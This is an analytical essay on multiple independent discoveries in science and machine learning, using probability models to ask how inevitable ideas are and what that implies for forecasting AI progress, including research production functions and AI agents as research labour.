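When ideas have an average of one finder each, 42% of discoveries are multiples. People miss more than a third of the ideas, but a historian who saw only the discoveries might well conclude that every idea was bound to turn up. With an average of three finders, people miss only 5% of the ideas, and "inevitable" is a fair description of the rest. The top row has about the same rate of multiples as Hill and Stein found for protein structures.

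Some ideas attract far more attempts than others, so a high share of multiples doesn't show that people are missing few ideas, as it would if all ideas were equally easy to find. Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, treat discovery like collecting picture cards, where many draws repeat a card the collector already has. If 1,000 cards are equally common, the collector finds 63% of them in 1,000 draws, as in Price's harvest, and 95% in 3,000 draws. Their model also allows some cards to be rarer than others.

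Suppose half the ideas attract nine times as many attempts as the other half. A thousand attempts then find only 51% of the ideas, and 3,000 find 72%, because most of the extra attempts rediscover popular ideas. After the first thousand attempts, multiples make up 55% of the discoveries, compared with 42% when all ideas are equally popular. Unequal popularity therefore raises both the share of multiples and the share of ideas that nobody finds.

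### Fitting the model to the lists

Fitting the model to a list of multiples means inferring the average number of finders per idea, m, from the multiples alone. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to doubles is m/3. Merton's list of 264 multiples has 179 with two finders and 51 with three, which gives an m of about 0.85. The next table compares his list with the model at Price's average of one, and with a version in which ideas differ in popularity.

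| Finders | Merton's list | Average of 1 for every idea | Unequal popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 178 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 54 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 | 6 |

In *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton summarizes his 1978 study, which found that the Poisson model predicted almost all of the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He inferred that a large proportion of possible discoveries never get made, so scientific progress is largely indeterminate. He thought luck mattered so much that the genius theory was no more tenable than the theory that society determines discoveries. He also thought historians had greatly undercounted multiples, especially those with few finders.

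Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model, which they attribute to Merton. They looked at Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank and their own collection of breakthroughs. All four had a long tail, with more ideas that had many discoverers than the model predicts.

The two results can be reconciled. The simple model is close for discoveries with two, three or four finders, which make up 94% of Merton's list, but it fails badly for those with six or more. The last column of the table shows a much closer fit, based on the assumption that 95% of ideas have 0.7 finders on average and 5% have three. I chose those figures to fit the data, so the match doesn't prove they are right, but it shows that luck and unequal popularity are enough to produce a fairly long tail.

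Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that discoveries are inevitable because they arise from their historical context, not from isolated genius. A long tail is poor evidence for inevitability because it shows that finders concentrate on certain ideas. In the model behind the last column, nobody finds 47% of the ideas.

In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner raised a different objection to the simple Poisson model in *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change*. The model treats discoverers as if they never heard of one another, but scientists communicate. They proposed a model with negative contagion, in which one discovery makes another less likely, and argued that it explained the data better and supported the zeitgeist theory.

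Simonton replied in 1986 by comparing the mean with the variance, a measure of spread. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution. Negative contagion, in which one discovery discourages others, should make the variance smaller than the mean, because few ideas would have many discoverers. Simonton estimated that the two were nearly equal in all three lists he checked, with the variance slightly larger, as if one discovery encouraged the next. He still put the chance that nobody finds a given idea at over one third.

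This reply is inconclusive because differences in popularity also increase the variance, which could hide a good deal of negative contagion. News of a discovery might discourage many potential finders while the most popular ideas still attracted many researchers, and the two effects on the variance would roughly cancel.

Simonton's own simulations, also from 1986, show a more serious problem. He built six models of discovery by chance, adding complications such as a limited supply of ideas, news of successes and failures, and different odds of success. They all produced the same distribution of finders per discovery, but different numbers of ideas that nobody found. A list of multiples therefore can't establish how many ideas people missed, and a claim of inevitability depends on that number.

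Simonton's 1979 study, which favoured chance over zeitgeist and genius, examined the shape of the lists and also tested whether eminent scientists were involved in more multiples and whether they tended to be first. These tests are useful because, even if multiples arise by chance, a scientist who makes more attempts should share in more of them.

In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton calls the chance view "strikingly incompatible" with the view that society makes discoveries inevitable. But even under the chance view, inputs can make a discovery nearly inevitable, because they affect m, the average number of independent discoveries. If m rises to 10, the chance that nobody finds the idea falls to about 1 in 22,000.

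### What the gap measures

Timing gives more direct evidence of how inevitable a particular idea was, because the gap between two independent discoveries is how much later the idea would have arrived without the first.

Overcoming Bias' *The Function of Prizes* concludes that each simultaneous discoverer adds almost nothing to progress, so a prize meant to encourage discovery should go to neither. That policy could discourage discovery, since the hope of a prize may be why two people were working on the problem. Treating the gap between the two discoveries as the delay that losing the first finder would have caused also assumes that the second would have worked at the same speed without a rival, but Bahdanau's group, for one, hurried because it knew Google was ahead.

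It is easiest to estimate how long an idea would have been delayed without its discoverers when news of the discovery spreads poorly. A branching process models how a family line grows or dies out when each member has a random number of children. *Re-inventing Willis* dates its first discovery to 1845–1847 and lists rediscoveries in 1873–1875, 1922, 1929–1930, 1938, 1941 and 1944. If these were all independent, losing the first finders would have delayed the idea by 26 years, while losing the people who found it in 1938 would have delayed that rediscovery by three.

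Kolata's *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006) describes a discovery repeated even more often. "A Randomized Rule for Selecting Forecasts" showed how an investor who picked stocks at random and held them could beat professionals. Its authors then learned that people had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s, or about once every three years. One author said that none of the discoverers had realized their work wasn't original.

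### How publication hides long gaps

Usually the news does get around, and other people stop looking. Lipton (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, presents a model of this by his fellow computer scientist Ken Regan. After someone proves a theorem, other researchers remain independent only until they hear about it. If the news takes u years to spread, and the others would need D years on average to find a proof, then the chance of a second independent proof is

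1 − e^(−u/D)

Suppose news of a discovery takes three months to spread. If the other researchers would need ten years on average to make it themselves, a second finder appears in 2.5% of cases, and the average gap in those cases is about 6.5 weeks. If they would need one year, a second finder appears in 22% of cases, and the average gap is about 6.2 weeks. Losing the first finder would delay the discovery ten times as long in the first field as in the second, but the observed gaps are nearly the same, so historians can tell the two fields apart only by how often multiples occur.

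A gap like the seven weeks between the two attention papers of 2014 is therefore good evidence about what would have happened to that idea without its first discoverer. It doesn't show how long other ideas would have been delayed, because the average gap within famous pairs mostly reflects how fast news of the first discovery spreads.

### Long waits and sudden openings

Regan also tried to estimate how often mathematicians should expect two independent proofs. He took five theorems that each had two independent discoverers and counted the years from a clear statement of the problem to its solution. The prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, took 37 years from Bernhard Riemann's 1859 paper to the two proofs of 1896. The other four took between 6 and 53 years. Regan rounded the average to 25, allowed a generous year for news of a proof to spread, and put the chance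 of a second independent proof at about 4%.

Lipton's impression was that the true share of big results was higher in the fields he knew best, but people remember coincidences. Regan's estimate is also likely too high for theorems in general, because he used only problems with two finders, and those were probably easier than most. If Lipton's impression is right, the model is missing something.

Several commenters, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, suggested that the flaw was Regan's assumption that a theorem never gets easier to prove. Mathematicians keep inventing tools that bring old problems within reach. Suppose a problem is hopeless for 20 years, and then a new tool cuts the average wait for a proof to two years. The average wait from the start is 22 years, so Regan's method would give a 4% chance of a second proof within a year of the first. The actual chance is about 39%,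 provided that losing one searcher barely slows the rest.

The gap between discoveries helps distinguish steady luck from the arrival of inputs. As in the earlier example of ten groups, if the odds of discovery stayed constant, the gap before the second discovery would be about as long as the wait before the first. When two people often solve old problems in the same year, something probably changed shortly beforehand. The branching process shows a similar pattern over a longer period. After gaps of 26 and 47 years between discoveries, the next four gaps were three to eight years, so the odds of finding it had very likely risen by the 1920s.

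### Removing a person or removing a source

The change that prompts simultaneous discovery may itself be one person's work. In late September and early October 1984, editors of a mathematics journal received four announcements, within a few days, of the same new polynomial for telling knots apart, now called HOMFLY. The editors judged that the four groups had worked completely independently of one another, although recent work by Vaughan Jones had inspired all of them. The commenter who told this story on Lipton's blog argued that mathematicians could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s.

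If so, the gap of a few days doesn't show that the idea arrived when its inputs allowed. Losing any one of the four groups would have delayed the polynomial by days, but losing Jones might have delayed it by years, because all four groups started from his work. The gap between the groups doesn't indicate how long that delay would have been. The same is true of the two attention papers and the soft window that preceded them.

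Whitty calls such a source an "unlocking idea". For example, three independent proofs of a theorem about Moufang loops, a type of algebraic structure, appeared around 2003. All three depended on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman published in 1987. A teacher or a laboratory can also be the source. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, who both proved a theorem about finite algebras, were at the same institution at the critical time.

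Even the wording of a problem can lead several people to the same solution. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon told eight applied mathematicians over lunch that he had data following an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones, and asked for a smooth function to fit both. Simonton recounts that within minutes five of them found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, part of the work that won Planck a Nobel Prize. The formula was nearly inevitable for anyone given the question in that form, but Simon had already decided what to ask.

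Common causes can also reduce the number of multiples. Whitty suggests that very elaborate mathematical techniques make simultaneous discovery less likely, because the few people who can use them coordinate their work. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, used such techniques to prove a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks. Whitty thinks a second proof that year was very unlikely. The lack of a rival in such a case is weak evidence of genius, since the members of a small group may have avoided working on the same problem.

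### How much a short gap should change someone's mind

A simple calculation shows how much common causes matter. Suppose a second person finds an idea within a year of the first, and we want to know which of the three views this supports. For illustration, we can assume that other people would need an average of two years to find it under the inputs view, 40 under the genius view, and 2, 10 or 50, with equal probability, under the chance view.

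The probability of a second finder within a year is then 39% on the inputs view, 17% on the chance view and 2.5% on the genius view. If the three views start out equally likely, multiplying each view's starting probability by the matching figure and rescaling to total 100% raises the inputs view from 33% to 67% and lowers chance to 29% and genius to 4%. A second finder within a year is about 16 times as likely on the inputs view as on the genius view, but only 2.3 times as likely as on the chance view.

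Now suppose the two finders had a common cause, and let c be the probability that it would have produced a second finder within the year whichever view is right. If p is the original probability, the new one is

c + (1 − c) × p

| Value of c | Inputs | Chance | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% | 29% |

When c is 0.5, the short gap gives hardly any reason to prefer one view over another. Nobody can measure c precisely, but it must be well above zero for two groups that had read the same recent paper and were working on the same benchmark.

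This calculation also assumes that the person picked the idea without knowing that two groups had found it. If they picked it because two groups had found it within weeks of each other, the gap would be short whichever view is correct, so it is not evidence for any of them. A proper test needs ideas chosen for other reasons, such as the prize-winning papers suggested earlier.

Suppose 5 of 20 such ideas had a second, independent finder within a year. With the same illustrative delays, that result would be more than a thousand times as likely on the chance view as on the genius view, and about 1.7 times as likely on the chance view as on the inputs view. If the number were 8, the result would be about 19 times as likely on the inputs view as on the chance view. So if three of those eight second finders gave up when they saw the first paper and went uncounted, the evidence would favor chance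 instead of inputs.

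## What the cases share and what they mean for forecasts built on inputs

| Idea | Gap between finders | Independence | What was new at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete and Gumbel-Softmax, 2016 | 1 day | weak, with shared collaborators | the variational autoencoder |
| Variational autoencoder, 2013–14 | 27 days | good, with shared sources | a 2012 paper on noisy estimates, more interest in neural networks |
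| Flow matching, 2022 | 29 days for three groups | good, with shared sources | diffusion models that made good images |
| Attention, 2014 | 7 weeks | partial, with a shared source in 2013 | neural translation, fast GPUs |
| Reasoning models, 2024–25 | 130 days | weak, because OpenAI had announced its success | strong base models |
| Residual connections, 2015 | 7 months | doubtful | good results from networks of about 20 layers |
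| Convolution with backpropagation, 1987–89 | up to 2 years | partial | the popularity of backpropagation |
| GANs, 2010–14 | 4 years | good | GPUs, better units |
| Backpropagation for neural networks, 1974–85 | 8 years, then up to 3 | good | nothing obvious in 1974, more researchers by 1982 |
| Linear attention, 1991–2020 | 29 years | probably good | Transformers and long texts |
| Rectified units in deep networks, 2009–11 | up to 2 years, after a wait of over 20 | partial | nothing essential |
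| Transformer, 2017 | no second finder known | – | attention, faster GPUs |

In every case with a gap of less than a year, many people were already working on the problem, and somebody had published an important piece of the answer within the previous three years or so. Where the gap was longer, the pieces were usually old or scattered across several fields, and few people wanted the result.

New computing power separates the two groups less well. Reasoning models needed expensive base models that had only just become available. But an ordinary processor could train a variational autoencoder, and a computer of the early 1960s could probably have run backpropagation on a toy problem.

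The gaps in the table also partly reflect how fast news travels. All the gaps of less than a year date from after 2012, when researchers could read one another's papers online within days. Fast news can hide a long gap, because someone who would have found the idea years later reads about it first. The short gaps therefore do not show that long delays have ended. Forecasters can at least look in advance for many researchers working on the same problem and for a recent public result.

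### The production function for ideas

Growth economists describe the relation between research and new ideas with a production function. In 1995 Charles Jones published an influential version whose inputs were researchers and existing ideas. AI forecasters add compute. In the simplest form of the function that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use for AI companies,

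improvement per year = θ × Aᶠ × (Kᵍ × L¹⁻ᵍ)ᵖ

Here A is the quality of existing algorithms, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour and θ sets the scale. If a new algorithm needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, A doubles. The part in brackets combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort.

The exponent f describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Old ideas help people find new ones, but people also tend to find the easiest ideas first. If f is 0.5 and A has doubled, the same effort produces 1.41 times as much improvement. Since A is twice as large, its percentage growth has fallen to 71% of the old rate. If f were 1, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth, and if f were above 1, growth would speed up even if nobody added researchers or chips.

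The exponent p describes how well research effort adds up when people work in parallel. Doubling the effort doubles the improvement if p is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if p is 0.5. Duplicated discoveries are one reason p might be below 1.

The exponent g is compute's share of the effort. If g is 0.45 and p is 1, doubling compute alone multiplies the improvement by 1.37, doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.46, and doubling both multiplies it by 2.

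Together, f and p determine how much long-run progress a forecaster should expect from growing inputs. Percentage growth in A is proportional to Aᶠ⁻¹ × effortᵖ. It stays constant only if rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives

r = growth of A / growth of effort = p / (1 − f)

If f and p are both 0.5, r is 1, and effort must double every time A doubles. An r of 1 is also an important threshold for AI that can do AI research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and if r is above 1 and they have enough compute for experiments, each round of improvement would come faster than the last.

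Estimates of r are too uncertain to settle which side of the threshold it is on. Forecasters commonly estimate r by dividing the measured growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If inputs tripled every year, tenfold growth would make r about 2.1, while twofold growth would make it 0.63. Larger training runs also inflate the measured gains from some methods, though Davidson thinks this bias is small.

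Some of this efficiency comes from better training data rather than ideas about how networks should learn. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets and training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tested, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. Their networks were small and their tests fairly easy, so the ratio may be different for the largest models. Still, a forecaster who attributes all progress in A to inventions like attention is probably crediting them with a good deal of progress that came from data cleaning.

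### Replaceable finders and duplicated work

Suppose ten groups are looking for the same idea, and each has an independent 30% chance of finding it this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

A single group would have had a 30% chance of success, so ten groups put in ten times the effort for only about 3.2 times the chance that at least one succeeds. On average three of the ten succeed, and all but one of the successful groups duplicate another's work.

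If one of the ten groups gives up, the chance that somebody finds the idea falls from 97% to 96%. If an eleventh group joins, it rises to 98%. Losing or adding one group makes little difference because the others would probably find the idea anyway. Anyone who cites multiple discoveries to argue that a field would have made the same progress without its famous discoverers should also expect one more researcher to make little difference on the same problem.

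When many groups work on the same problem, some effort is wasted, but the date of the discovery becomes much easier to predict. A single group with a 30% chance of success each year would take a little over three years on average, and it could easily take eight. At least one of ten such groups working independently would probably succeed in the first year.

Going from one group to ten in this example corresponds to an exponent p of about 0.5, but p varies with the level of crowding. If each group had a 1% chance, ten groups together would have a 9.6% chance, and p would be about 0.98. Price's model of blindfolded apple pickers gives a rough conversion from the rate of multiples to p. If multiples make up 2.5% of discoveries, as with protein structures, 1% more attempts produce about 0.98% more discoveries. If multiples make up 42%, the increase is 0.58%, and at 84% it is 0.16%.

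Nobody has a reliable rate of multiples for machine learning, so the cases can't provide a value of p for the whole field. They suggest that p is low for the obvious next step on a popular problem. The same researchers would discover more if they worked on different ideas. Ten groups working on ten separate ideas, each with the same 30% chance, would make three discoveries on average, compared with about one if they all worked on the same idea.

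All this assumes that one group's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Rosenblatt and Widrow both used all-or-nothing neurons, and for years neither could train several layers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every group has made the same mistaken assumption and will fail, and that otherwise each has a 60% chance of success. Every group still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is now 50% instead of 97%. Adding a hundred more groups with the same assumption would barely change it. Funding a few people who reject the assumption could help much more, but they would count the same as anyone else in a tally of inputs.

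Secrecy also affects p. DeepSeek and Moonshot both spent effort working out a training method that OpenAI already had. If companies publish less, more of their research will repeat what a competitor has done, and the same total number of researchers will produce fewer new ideas.

### Did compute or people bring the ideas?

Both the number of people working on neural networks and the compute available to them grew enormously after 2012, partly because GPUs made the field attractive. The historical cases therefore can't show which input mattered more.

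Suppose research compute grows fourfold every year and the number of researchers doubles. One forecaster gives compute an exponent of 0.4 and researchers 0.2, while another gives compute 0.1 and researchers 0.8. Both predict that the rate of new ideas will double each year, so past data can't show which is right. If compute then stops growing while hiring continues, the first expects the rate to rise by 15% a year and the second by 74%.

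Whitfill and Wu tried to separate two inputs, compute and people, by looking at how companies responded to their prices. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using 1% more compute per employee, σ is 1. A value well above 1 means that compute and people can replace each other fairly easily. A value near 0 means that adding more of one is almost useless without more of the other.

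Their two estimates support opposite conclusions. Using total research compute, they found a σ of 2.58, which implies that doubling relative wages leads a company to use about six times as much compute per employee. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, they found a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

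Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But their largest models grew too, so a nearly full-sized experiment became more expensive. How far compute can substitute for researchers depends on whether they can learn what they need from small experiments. Bahdanau could, with a single GPU, but DeepSeek's early attempts with small reasoning models failed.

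Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of nearly full-sized experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

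The value of σ matters a lot for forecasts in which AI supplies much of the labour. Suppose research labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, and the two start with equal weight. Total effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1, but does not quite double if σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below 1, better software alone will not produce explosive progress unless f is above 1, which they find fairly implausible.

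### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center that year, published a long exchange about whether AI progress can be forecast from trends. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined parts of it.

Christiano expected fairly smooth progress. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system that does something extremely valuable, somebody will probably build one that does it a little worse. He thought large sudden jumps were most likely in neglected areas, because once a technology is worth billions, many competitors look for improvements and leave few big ones for a single group to find. In an earlier essay, which the two men discussed, he had predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before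 it first doubled in one year.

Yudkowsky thought trends could look smooth for years and then stop being a useful guide. His examples were the first nuclear chain reaction and human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain eventually led to spaceflight. He also doubted that an industry with large investments has necessarily noticed its best opportunities. In an essay that December, he criticized a forecast by Cotra that compared the compute needed for transformative AI with estimates for the human brain. He argued that the compute needed depends on the algorithm, so someone who doesn't know the algorithm can't work out the date from the price of chips.

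Multiple independent discoveries support Christiano's view that one company is unlikely to keep an advance to itself for long when several groups are close to it. But an idea that many people are close to can still cause a large jump. OpenAI's o1 was such a jump, and two other companies matched it within months. Without OpenAI, the jump might have come later, but it would not necessarily have been smaller.

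The long delays fit Yudkowsky's view better. Rectified units were useful and took little compute, but researchers overlooked them for two decades. Christiano could fairly answer that the field was small and poorly funded for most of that time. I think that is a good answer for the 1990s, but the lack of known delays from the past few years only weakly supports it, because nobody can list the simple ideas that researchers are still missing.

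Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term predictions on which they clearly disagreed, but one was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Using 8% and 16%, someone who had trusted both men equally would raise the weight they put on Yudkowsky's view from one half to two thirds. However, both men thought the result unlikely, and it is a single test.

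A more direct test of smooth trends comes from 13 models that OpenAI trained between 2022 and 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old trend would have badly underestimated the later improvement. But this doesn't refute forecasts based on inputs, because compute and AI assistance were growing too, and a forecaster who had tracked them might have expected some acceleration.

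### AI agents as research labour

Training compute alone has become a poor guide to progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

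These statements are compatible because a company also needs compute to test ideas that never reach the final training run. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably pays for serving customers, so it doesn't measure research compute either. A forecaster needs to know how a company divides its chips, and companies rarely publish this.

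Compute can now also supply labour. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as

L = H + A × C / c

where H is the number of human researchers, C is the compute available for running AI, and c is the compute that one AI researcher would need at the starting level of efficiency. This makes the old problem of separating compute from headcount harder, because buying chips now raises both.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) puts AI agents' running time inside the company at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times the human amount and, with a labour exponent of 0.55, progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. If an agent's day were worth a quarter as much, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

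The agents are still uneven substitutes for people. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that they completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, as Udinmwen (2026) also reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In the September account, high-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote, and more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

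OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025. The company links this to their use of agents but notes that its compute had grown too, so the two inputs are hard to separate even with its internal records.

The same difficulty affects an outside estimate for Anthropic. The evaluation group METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would have expanded its research compute to keep its faster researchers busy, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share below half. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55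 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the growth, and people and AI together account for the other 55%.

These exponents are rough judgments, but they agree with at least one other guess. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would roughly double overall progress, and 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. Outsiders can't check the Anthropic estimate thoroughly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors could use the ideas if they knew them.

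AI agents may also duplicate one another's work more than people do. Thousands of copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share many mistaken assumptions. In the earlier example, a shared assumption limited ten groups to a 50% chance of success, and adding more such groups hardly helped. Different instructions and random choices will make the agents vary somewhat, and they can try far more variations than a human team. But a forecaster who counts each agent as an independent researcher will probably expect too many new ideas.
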